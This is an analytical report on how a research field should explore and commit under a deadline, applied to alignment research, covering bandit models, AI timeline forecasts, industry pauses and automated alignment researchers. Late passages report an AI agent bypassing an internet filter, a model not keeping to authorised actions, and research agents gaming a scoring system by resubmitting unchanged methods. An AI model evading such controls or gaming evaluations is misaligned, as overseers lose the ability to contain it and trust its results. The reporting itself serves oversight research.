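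People study these two projects because they succeeded, and we might draw different lessons from parallel programmes that failed. The cases show that a well-funded project can explore several paths without losing time, but we can't infer from them how often this works.

### Work that has to wait

Serial work consists of steps that must be done in order, usually because each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel work consists of tasks that different people can do at the same time. If an approach needs 12 months of serial work and 48 person-months of perfectly divisible parallel work, n people can finish it in 12 + 48/n months. It therefore takes more than 12 months no matter how many people work on it.

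| People | 1 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to finish | 60 | 24 | 16 | 13 |

Adding the first few people saves years, but going from 12 people to 48 saves only three months. No number of people can bring the total below 12 months, so if the deadline is ten months away, the approach will miss it whatever the budget.

Both historical projects had steps like this. Los Alamos couldn't discover the problem with plutonium until a reactor had made enough of it to measure, and more physicists in 1943 would not have made the reactor run sooner. Vaccine companies ran some animal studies alongside human trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, but all of them still tested a small number of people before moving to thousands. For the first two vaccines, recruiting more volunteers could not have shortened the three or four weeks between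 the two doses, or the roughly two months that researchers then spent watching for side effects.

The companies that manufactured early were guessing the result of an earlier step, which is the main way money can shorten a serial chain. Guessing works well when there are few possible results. A vaccine would either succeed or fail, so a company only had to prepare for success and risk wasting some doses. Longer chains are harder. If a step has four possible results and the next step depends on which one occurs, four teams can start the next step immediately, but three of them will waste their effort. If every step branches this way, starting the third step at the same time takes 16 teams, and starting the fourth takes 64.

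Research is often partly serial even when the approaches look separate, because people learn from failures. Scherer found that the case for trying things in sequence becomes stronger when one project's results improve the next one's chances. Suppose again that a field has five approaches. The first has a 10% chance of success, and each failure adds five percentage points to the chance of every approach tried later. The table compares three schedules, assuming that failures in the same round teach the field as much as the same number in sequence.

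| Schedule | Success by end of round 1 | By end of round 2 | By end of round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at once | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Three, then two | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One at a time | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

Trying one approach at a time is best if the field has time for all five rounds and worst if it has time for only one or two. Splitting the approaches over two rounds gives most of the benefit of learning. Similarly, in Scherer's calculations for drug research, splitting the trials over two periods raised profits substantially, and further periods added little. If only one round fits before the deadline, the field does best to start all five approaches now, even though it would learn more by waiting.

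## When should a field stop exploring and commit?

A field has to stop exploring before the deadline, because it still needs time to build the approach it chooses and check that it works. The last date on which it can choose, called the commitment date, is the deadline minus the time that building and checking will take. If the deadline is four years away and building and checking take eighteen months, researchers can explore for thirty months.

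Both of these numbers are estimates, and errors in them move the commitment date.

| Months to deadline | Months to build and check | Months left to explore |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 | 30 |
| 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 48 | 27 | 21 |
| 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 24 | 27 | −3 |

A one-month error in the estimated deadline or build time moves the commitment date by a month, but exploration time changes by a much larger percentage than the estimates do. If the deadline is 25% closer than the field thought, researchers lose 40% of their exploration time. If building also takes 50% longer, they lose 70%. In the last row, the commitment date passed three months ago, so the field can only use an approach that is quicker to build.

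A field that uses its best guesses about the deadline and the time needed for building and checking to decide when to commit will often finish late. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 36, 48 or 60 months away, and building and checking are equally likely to take 12, 18 or 27 months, whatever the deadline. Based on the middle estimates, the field would commit at month 30 and finish in time in five of the nine combinations, or 56%. If it commits at month 18, it finishes in time in eight, or 89%. Exploring for the extra year is worthwhile only if it makes the field more than 1.6 times as likely to choose correctly, for example by raising that chance from 50% to over 80%.

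The final check may also show that the approach doesn't work, so a field that wants time to build a replacement needs two eighteen-month periods and has to make its first choice by month 12. But if nine of the eighteen months go on test environments and monitoring tools that any approach would need, engineers can build those while researchers explore, and the field can wait until month 39 to commit.

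### Only the last choice counts

In Zollman's model, researchers always use the treatment that looks better, and every bad result along the way counts against them. For a field working towards a commitment date, the final choice is what matters, because an experiment on a poor approach uses up time but usually does no other harm.

Computer scientists call this problem fixed-budget best-arm identification. An arm is one option in a bandit problem, and the budget is the number of trials available. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025), it requires more exploration than the usual bandit problem, in which the chooser tries to lose as little as possible during the trials. A common measure of success is simple regret, which *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) defines as the expected gap between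 the best option and the one chosen. A field without a deadline could instead keep testing until it reached a chosen level of confidence, say 95%.

One simple rule for a fixed budget is successive halving. The chooser divides the budget equally among several stages, shares each stage's portion equally among the surviving options, and drops the worse half at the end of each stage. According to *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023), this is close to the best possible rule when all the options give equally noisy results. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the effort for each surviving option in a stage as:

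effort per option = B ÷ (S × log₂ n)

Here B is the total budget, S is the number of options remaining, and n is the number at the start. The logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. With eight approaches and 240 team-months, log₂ 8 is 3, so there are three stages of 80 team-months each.

| Stage | Approaches | Team-months for each | Total for each survivor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
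| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 |

If the field had divided its effort equally, every approach would have had 30 team-months. Halving gives the two finalists 70 each, which helps because the last comparison is usually the hardest. Suppose the best approach is 3 points better than its closest rival on some test and 10 points better than the other six, and that a result from one team-month has a random error of about 10 points. The field then picks the best approach about 88% of the time with an equal split and about 96% of the time with halving. The chance of cutting the best approach before the final is well under 1%, because several much worse approaches would have to look better than it at the same time.

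Eight teams can do 240 team-months of work in the thirty months of the first example. Each approach gets one team for ten months, then the four survivors get two teams each, and the two finalists get four each. This assumes that four teams learn four times as fast as one. If the work is mostly serial, the later stages will produce less evidence than the table implies. If the commitment date moved to month 18, the eight teams would have 144 team-months, and the three stages would shrink to 6, 12 and 24 team-months per approach.

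Jamieson and Talwalkar also describe a "doubling trick" for choosers who don't know their budget. The chooser runs the whole procedure on a small budget, then keeps repeating it, doubling the budget each time. A field that didn't know its deadline could run tournaments of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, ending at months 3, 9, 21 and 45. If it suddenly had to commit at month 30, it would have the winner of the 12-month tournament. The latest finished tournament would always have lasted at least a quarter of the time that had passed, and teams can do better by carrying over what they have learned.

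### Approaches that look bad at first

Successive halving works badly when a good approach takes a long time to show its value. Suppose approach A starts at 60 and never improves, while approach B starts at 30 and gains one point per team-month until it reaches 90. After 10 team-months B scores only 40, and the field will drop it if four other approaches are doing better. B would have caught up with A after 30 team-months and led by 30 points after 60.

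The field can protect B by starting with fewer approaches and giving each more time. The table applies the halving formula to the same 240 team-months.

| Approaches at the start | Team-months for each before the first cut | Total for each finalist |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.75 | 56 |
| 8 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |

If it starts with four approaches, B has caught up with A by the first cut. But if researchers can't tell in advance which four of the eight are most promising, they will leave out the best one half the time. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) studies this tradeoff for hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training a machine learning model. It recommends starting with many candidates if quality usually shows early or most candidates are poor, and with few if quality shows late or the candidates are hard to tell apart.

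Usually nobody knows which of these is true. Li and colleagues' solution, Hyperband, runs several halving schedules, some with many candidates and short trials and others with few candidates and long trials, and keeps the best result overall. They report that it was 5 to 30 times as fast as popular alternatives on a variety of problems. But a research field can't try hundreds of approaches the way engineers can try hundreds of settings. If a field split its 240 team-months equally among schedules that start with eight, four and two approaches, the first schedule would give each approach only about three team-months before the first cut. Exempting one or two slow approaches from the early cuts would be a hedge that takes fewer team-months.

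Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, analyse options that improve as people work on them, with each improvement no larger than the last. The best option can then depend on the budget. In the example above, a field should choose A if its budget is short and B if it is long. Mussi and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, no method is guaranteed to beat a random guess, because a chooser must work on each weaker option long enough to be sure it won't overtake the others.

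In one of their simulations, with five options, the best option changed at a budget of 185 trials. With smaller budgets, every method chose wrongly more than 20% of the time. A method that dropped options one by one needed more than 1,000 trials to get its errors below 5%. Another method projected each option's recent rate of improvement to the end of the budget, compared the projections, and chose correctly soon after 185 trials. However, it had spent so many trials on the other options that the one it chose was still underdeveloped. A field could likewise identify the right approach without having done enough work on it to use it.

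These results suggest that researchers should compare approaches partly by how fast they are improving. This is easier with scores on a fixed test than in alignment research, where some theoretical work may produce nothing testable for years. An early cut would eliminate that work whether or not it was going to succeed. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that if nobody knows how quickly an option will reach its final quality, no finite amount of testing can prove that it is the best one, or that it isn't. A field that cuts slow approaches early is therefore relying on judgement, because it doesn't yet have the evidence.

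### Ways to keep rival approaches alive

A schedule like this needs somebody to assign teams to approaches. In most fields researchers choose their own projects, so philosophers have looked for other ways to produce transient diversity.

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, collect eight such mechanisms, including sparse networks, copying errors, reluctance to switch and distrust of outsiders. They argue that each works by keeping a variety of solutions under consideration for longer, and that any mechanism that does this will improve the answer a group finally agrees on. Their evidence comes from several kinds of model, including bandit and landscape models. In another kind, players combine ingredients into potions and can use successful potions as ingredients in later ones. When people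 played this as a game, over half of the partly connected groups overcame the limits that their early discoveries placed on later ones, but none of the fully connected groups did.

The breadth of this evidence makes the principle more credible, but the principle gives a field with a deadline less guidance than it seems to. Smaldino and colleagues consider only the quality of the final answer, not the time it takes to reach it. The principle also applies only when variety is transient, so it doesn't cover Zollman's stubborn, sparsely connected communities, whose variety often outlasted the simulation. Smaldino and colleagues' survey also assumes that everyone can agree on how good each solution is, which alignment researchers often can't.

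The mechanisms differ in whether the variety ends in time for the field to commit, and in whether an institution such as a funder or a journal can produce that variety.

| Mechanism | Does it end in time? | Can an institution apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share less | Only if somebody sets a date for sharing | Within one project, yes; across a field, hardly |
| Researchers are stubborn or favour evidence for their own views | Unreliably; the field may stay divided | No |
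| Groups distrust each other | Unreliably | It could, but it shouldn't |
| Companies keep results private | When the company chooses to publish | It can require publication after a set time |
| Funders reserve money for less popular approaches | Yes, when the grants expire | Yes |
| Funders hold a lottery among credible proposals | Yes, when the grants expire | Yes |

Teams within a single project can share less for a limited time to avoid picking up each other's mistakes. The Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole, had four imaging teams that worked in isolation with different methods and then met to compare their images. A whole field can't do this easily, because researchers want to publish, and those who don't hear about a failed experiment may waste months repeating it.

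Distrust keeps approaches alive partly by making some people ignore good evidence. Smaldino and colleagues describe a model in which a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results, while the marginalised group learns from both. Compared with a field where everybody listens, the marginalised group finds the right answer more often and the dominant group less often. Even apart from the injustice, this is a bad way to reach a decision that the whole field has to act on. Private research has a similar drawback, since a company can learn from everyone else's published results without sharing its own.

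Reserved funding does best on both tests because a funder can decide in advance how much variety to pay for and when to stop. But laboratories with specialised equipment can't switch approaches every ten months, so a funder may have to support a few unpopular laboratories continuously. Researchers who take on unpromising work are less likely to make a discovery and may need some other reward. Funders also have to coordinate, or they may all back the same favourite. If experts disagree about which approaches are promising, a funder can hold a lottery among the credible proposals instead of settling the dispute.

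Exploration may not even require anyone to work on an approach they think is worse than their current one. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) simulated two communities of 100 agents working on the rugged problems that Lazer and Friedman had used. In one community, agents copied the best solution they could see, and in the other, they copied a random neighbour whose solution was better than their own. The community that copied the best solution led early and agreed sooner, but the other usually finished with a better solution and lost less accuracy as the number of links between agents grew.

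This was less reliable when agents copied each other in every round, because they had no time to improve one solution before adopting the next. Mixed communities fell between the two pure ones. Their members who always copied the best solution did better early on and later shared in what the others had found, so free-riding is tempting here too. A funder could get some of the same effect with a lottery among proposals that beat the current standard, instead of always choosing the top one.

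### Acting together without believing together

Consensus concerns what researchers act on, so they can still have private doubts. A researcher who doubts the leading approach may help build it anyway because there is no time to build two. Another may think the leading approach is probably right and still spend the year testing a rival because they think someone should.

*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, uses a bandit model to separate how researchers form beliefs from how they choose what to test. Groups of 3 to 12 simulated researchers see all of the group's results and choose between options with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500. In some groups, researchers ignore their colleagues' opinions and use only the evidence. In others, they conciliate, either by moving to the average opinion after every round or by becoming less confident when they disagree. Justin and colleagues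 combined each of these habits with different rules for choosing what to test, and ran every combination 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds.

When researchers always tested the option they thought better, groups whose members conciliated (moved their opinions toward each other's) found the right answer less often, because everyone came to hold the same opinion and test the same option. Conciliating did no harm when researchers tested the option they thought worse in about one round in 200. When researchers instead had to wait ten rounds before switching, groups that ignored opinions still did better, but the gap was small with a 50-round wait. Among groups of ten with that longer wait, 95.7% of those that ignored opinions found the right answer, compared with 93.1% of those that conciliated.

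Justin and colleagues gave their groups 10,000 rounds. In that time, ten researchers who each test the less popular option once in 200 rounds produce about 500 batches of results on it, enough to estimate its success rate with a typical error of about 0.0007, slightly less than the difference between the options. In 1,000 rounds they would produce only 50 batches, and the typical error would be about 0.002, twice the difference. To produce 500 batches in 1,000 rounds, they would each have to test the less popular option once in 20 rounds. A field with a close deadline therefore needs to give a larger share of its effort to minority approaches.

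A field can use this separation to reach a provisional consensus, in which nearly everyone builds on one standard approach while a few teams keep testing its rivals. Unlike postponing the decision, this lets developers know which approach to build, and the field can still find out if the standard is wrong.

Provisional consensus is less useful after the commitment date than before it. In the original example, the field commits at month 30 and has eighteen months left. If a team shows at month 36 that a rival approach is better, the field can switch only if somebody can build the rival in twelve months. By month 45, a switch is almost certainly impossible unless the deadline is later than expected. Tests that show the standard approach is unsafe remain useful until the system is released, if developers are willing to delay. The field should agree in advance on what result would make it abandon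 the standard, because people who have spent a year building something will explain away bad results.

### Hydroxychloroquine

In the spring of 2020, doctors had to treat COVID-19 before any treatment had good evidence behind it. An early trial in France seemed to show that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the virus from patients' throats. In a similar trial, 13 of 15 patients given the drug had cleared the virus after a week, compared with 14 of 15 given ordinary care. According to *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*, clearing the virus did not always go with recovery, so even consistent results would have left doctors unsure whether the drug helped. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless authorised its emergency use on 28 March.

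British researchers ran RECOVERY, a trial in 176 hospitals that randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, or to usual care. They extended the trial to children on 9 May 2020 and published the hydroxychloroquine results later that year. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the early literature, gives the main figures.

| | Hydroxychloroquine | Usual care |
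|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,561 | 3,155 |
| Died within 28 days | 421 (27.0%) | 790 (25.0%) |
| Left hospital alive within 28 days | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The difference in deaths may be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from 3% fewer deaths with the drug to 23% more, so they rule out a large benefit for hospital patients.

RECOVERY's size was one reason to trust this answer. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* combined 26 trials of the drug, half of which had 95 patients or fewer. If a quarter of patients die and a trial of 95 divides them into two equal groups, luck alone will typically produce a gap of about 9 percentage points between the groups' death rates. In RECOVERY, the typical gap from luck is about 1.4 points. RECOVERY had only about 27 patients per hospital in this comparison, so a single hospital working alone would have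 produced another small trial. The organisers got a large trial quickly because all the hospitals worked in parallel under the same protocol.

Random assignment mattered at least as much, because it kept both options under test whatever the doctors believed. Zollman's communities lack that protection. If every hospital had adopted hydroxychloroquine after the first encouraging reports, doctors would have treated thousands more patients without learning whether it worked.

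Adding up the results of all 26 trials would also have misled people by making hydroxychloroquine look helpful. In the combined data, 14.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 16.9% of the others. This difference arises because RECOVERY's patients were much more likely to die than most other trials' patients, and two thirds of them were in the usual-care group, which raises that group's combined death rate. Without RECOVERY, 6.7% of patients died in each group. Comparing death rates within each trial avoids this error.

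RECOVERY's organisers also chose a main outcome that doctors cared about, death from any cause within 28 days (*Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*). The outcome was unambiguous, and the last patient's result was available four weeks after enrolment. Alignment researchers may have to wait much longer for such a clear result if an approach works on today's models and fails only on much more capable ones.

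The trial also covered only patients already in hospital, so it answered only part of the question in the public debate. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports results for higher-risk patients treated at home. Seven of 190 patients on the drug went into hospital or died, compared with six of 194 on usual care. With so few events, the drug could have cut the odds of hospital admission or death by almost two thirds or tripled them, so this trial could not settle whether the drug helped people at home.

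## How much alignment research can be done before transformative AI arrives?

To set a sensible commitment date, a field needs some idea of how much time it has and how much research it can do in that time. The amount of alignment research that can be done before transformative AI arrives is the calendar time left multiplied by the speed of research. Three years at twice today's speed would allow as much research as six years at today's speed. Forecasters disagree about the calendar time by decades, and the speed is also uncertain now that AI systems do some of the research.

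### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that explains its methods in unusual detail, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

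In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the group's dates slightly closer and added a simpler method. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months left = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

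Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The table keeps the required uplift at 20 and varies the other two numbers, using figures that Lifland and colleagues discuss. The low estimates come from an experiment by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks these estimates are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

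| Uplift today | Doubling time (months) | Months left | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (METR, high end) | 5 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (METR, low end) | 5 | 44 | April 2030 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 75 in how much AI has already added to engineers' speed, but their dates are only three years apart. The method is more sensitive to the assumption of steady growth. If the doubling time were ten months, Kokotajlo's date would move to early 2030.

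The group's model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the three authors, lowers these to 60% and 80% to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed. All three authors' forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would push the real dates back.

An Automated Coder is not yet transformative AI, and other forecasters use other milestones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recently shortened his estimate for human-level AI to two or three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target date for an automated AI researcher. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has questions about a weak and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting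 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of specialists. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, gives his own distribution and reproduces one of Kokotajlo's.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
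| Hassabis | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all mental work | Median 2030 |
| Ord | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 |

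Different definitions explain part of the gap. An AI could transform society while losing to good professionals in a few occupations, so the experts' median of 2050 may be compatible with a much earlier deadline for alignment. That median also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. The Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert underestimates progress.

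The early dates have weaknesses too. OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company has reasons to advertise it. Hassabis has admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. In December 2025 he still said that human-level AI might be five to ten years away.

Several forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, after METR reported on AI development inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz covers the reactions in his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI becomes able to fully automate AI research during 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's latest figure. He complains that people who changed their minds because of one report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described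 their own pace. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Ord's milestone is the closest to this report's deadline, but he doesn't think anyone can date it precisely. His 80% interval is three to 100 years, and in an August 2026 interview with Wiblin he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### Planning over a spread of dates

Researchers who accept a spread this wide still have to choose what to work on. Suppose a team can take on one of two projects. Project A adds 4 percentage points to the chance that alignment succeeds, provided the field has at least one more year. Project B adds 10 points but needs at least six years. If one year is certain, B has the higher expected benefit when the probability of having six years is above 40%. If even one year is uncertain, B is better when having six years is more than 40% as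 likely as having one.

Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On that forecast, the probability of having six years before it arrives is a little under 80%, so B is worth almost twice as much as A.

Under Kokotajlo's forecast, B is worth nearly as much as A. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A six-year project that starts in January 2027 ends in January 2033, at the end of the next term, so the probability that it finishes in time is 0.13 + 0.24 = 0.37. That makes B worth 3.7 points, compared with at most 4 for A. B is worth this much because Kokotajlo's distribution has a long tail. Someone who knew only his median of 2030 would assume that B couldn't finish in time.

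The team might also be able to redesign project B to produce usable results along the way, so that it loses much less to an uncertain deadline. Suppose it can deliver 3 of its 10 points after two years and the other 7 at the end. On Kokotajlo's figures, the probability of having two years from January 2027 is 72%, so the redesigned project is worth 0.72 × 3 + 0.37 × 7, or about 4.8 points, and now beats A even for someone with short timelines.

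### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

These calculations treat a percentage point as worth the same whenever transformative AI arrives. But if it arrives in two years, only people who can start now can help. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this justifies putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone suggests.

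His argument assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The benefit of one more researcher-year is then inversely proportional to the total. If the field will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before an early deadline and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year of work is worth ten times as much in the early case. He compares the two like this:

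value of early-date work ÷ value of late-date work = (P(early) ÷ P(late)) × (aim at early ÷ aim at late) × (total work by late date ÷ total work by early date)

"Aim" is how well people today can tell what will be useful. He asked colleagues in Oxford to estimate each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work for the early date has over three times the direct value of work for the later date, even though the early date is less than a quarter as likely.

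This figure is uncertain. He had only eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others, and multiplying them gives anything from about 0.1, using the lowest estimates, to about 150, using the highest. He also counted any date up to 2035 as early, a range that now includes several of the median forecasts above, so the first ratio should probably be higher today. The total amount of work to expect before 2035 will have changed as well.

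Cotton-Barratt also describes a case that favours later dates. Some work makes a field grow, such as training students who will later train others. If that growth continues at a steady rate, making the field 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger at the late date, so the larger total no longer reduces the value of late-date work. In the example above, ten researcher-years of experiments are 1% of the early total but 0.1% of the late one, while ten researcher-years of teaching that eventually produce a hundred researcher-years of work are 1% of the late total. With his colleagues' estimates, this second calculation makes late-date work about one and a half times as valuable as early-date work.

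Ord's earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), puts more weight on how badly people judge distant problems. Someone who does specific research decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong method, or do work that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. He thought it was better to act early when trying to change the field's direction, recruit people, or do research whose many steps must be done in sequence, though he was least sure about the last. A survey of experts at the time gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. With much less time left, today's researchers can see more of the problem, and this reason to wait has weakened.

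A more recent objection is that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth more if the transition came later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if it does so by 2027. A slower transition would give institutions more time to prevent a few people from seizing power. On these estimates, ignoring how likely each date is, a researcher should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she can reduce the risk of a takeover by at least 30 to 50% more in it than in the 2035 scenario.

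Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably pass this test, and funders probably don't. Few projects could spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028, since someone would first have to train the staff. The number of people working on such problems has grown by 10 to 25% a year, so at that rate it would be two to six times as large in eight years. How much extra weight to give early dates therefore depends on who is choosing, because a funder with a large endowment can often do better by waiting, while a researcher with a finished experimental design gains little from it.

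In his newer essay, Ord says governments and universities should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early. But he suspects that AI safety professionals, who already accept the argument, may have gone from preparing for an early arrival to betting on one.

### Moving the deadline

Forecasts that assume the fastest feasible pace can be wrong because developers may choose to go slower, as some did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused some riskier training for several weeks.

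On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A Reuters story from the same month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that the company dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

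The pauses whose length is known lasted a few weeks. The shelved release doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI for long either. According to *2027*, a post on a personal blog, by mid-November the company had rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, as highly capable of helping to improve AI. A pause can also interrupt alignment research, because a company that stops its best models from using tools also stops any automated researchers that run on them.

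Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants more time. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them and then coordinate the pace of progress, with cooperation between countries as the last step. Anthropic committed to the first step. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it (*Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*).

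Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) describes the president's opposition to slowing down. Christiano, by contrast, wants a full pause until alignment and security are much better. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that Kokotajlo's group has published a "Plan A" in which international rules would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

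An extra year would help most if the deadline is close. If building and checking take 18 months, as in the earlier example, a deadline 24 months away leaves six months to explore. One extra year would triple that time, and two would multiply it by five. If the deadline is ten years away, an extra year would add only 12% to the time for exploring.

A delay also changes which projects are worth starting. If Kokotajlo's 35% for the next presidential term is spread evenly over its four years, delaying every date by one year raises the probability of having six years from 37% to about 46%. Project B is then worth 4.6 points, more than A even on his forecast. But if companies keep buying chips during a slowdown, they may catch up quickly afterwards, and the deadline would move by less than the length of the slowdown.

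### What automated researchers can do

The other factor is speed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can do alignment research at Anthropic, where two of the three worked. They chose ten kinds of model misbehavior that already had tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), obeying jailbreaks and seeking power.

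For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier work that four other agents had written. Each of the five proposed a way to retrain a small model, wrote up the plan as a short paper before seeing any result, and had another AI check its code. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's results and copy each other's code.

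The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another gives an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%, and a method that makes no progress on any one test scores zero. The rules also banned training on answers from a stronger model and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

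The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI questioned the model over several turns. When the agents optimised for only one test, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had each written a paper on at least one of the failures and averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

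The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's other abilities. The cost comparison is harder to dismiss. The computing for an agent's own reasoning costs about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the training chips. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

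Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, it brought that version to 65% on a broad alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was training it to do well on. The gains may also disappear after further training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

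Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide what they did.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same model, Opus 4.8, and got a very different result. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data faces unfamiliar inputs. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then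 graded its work as conference reviewers would.

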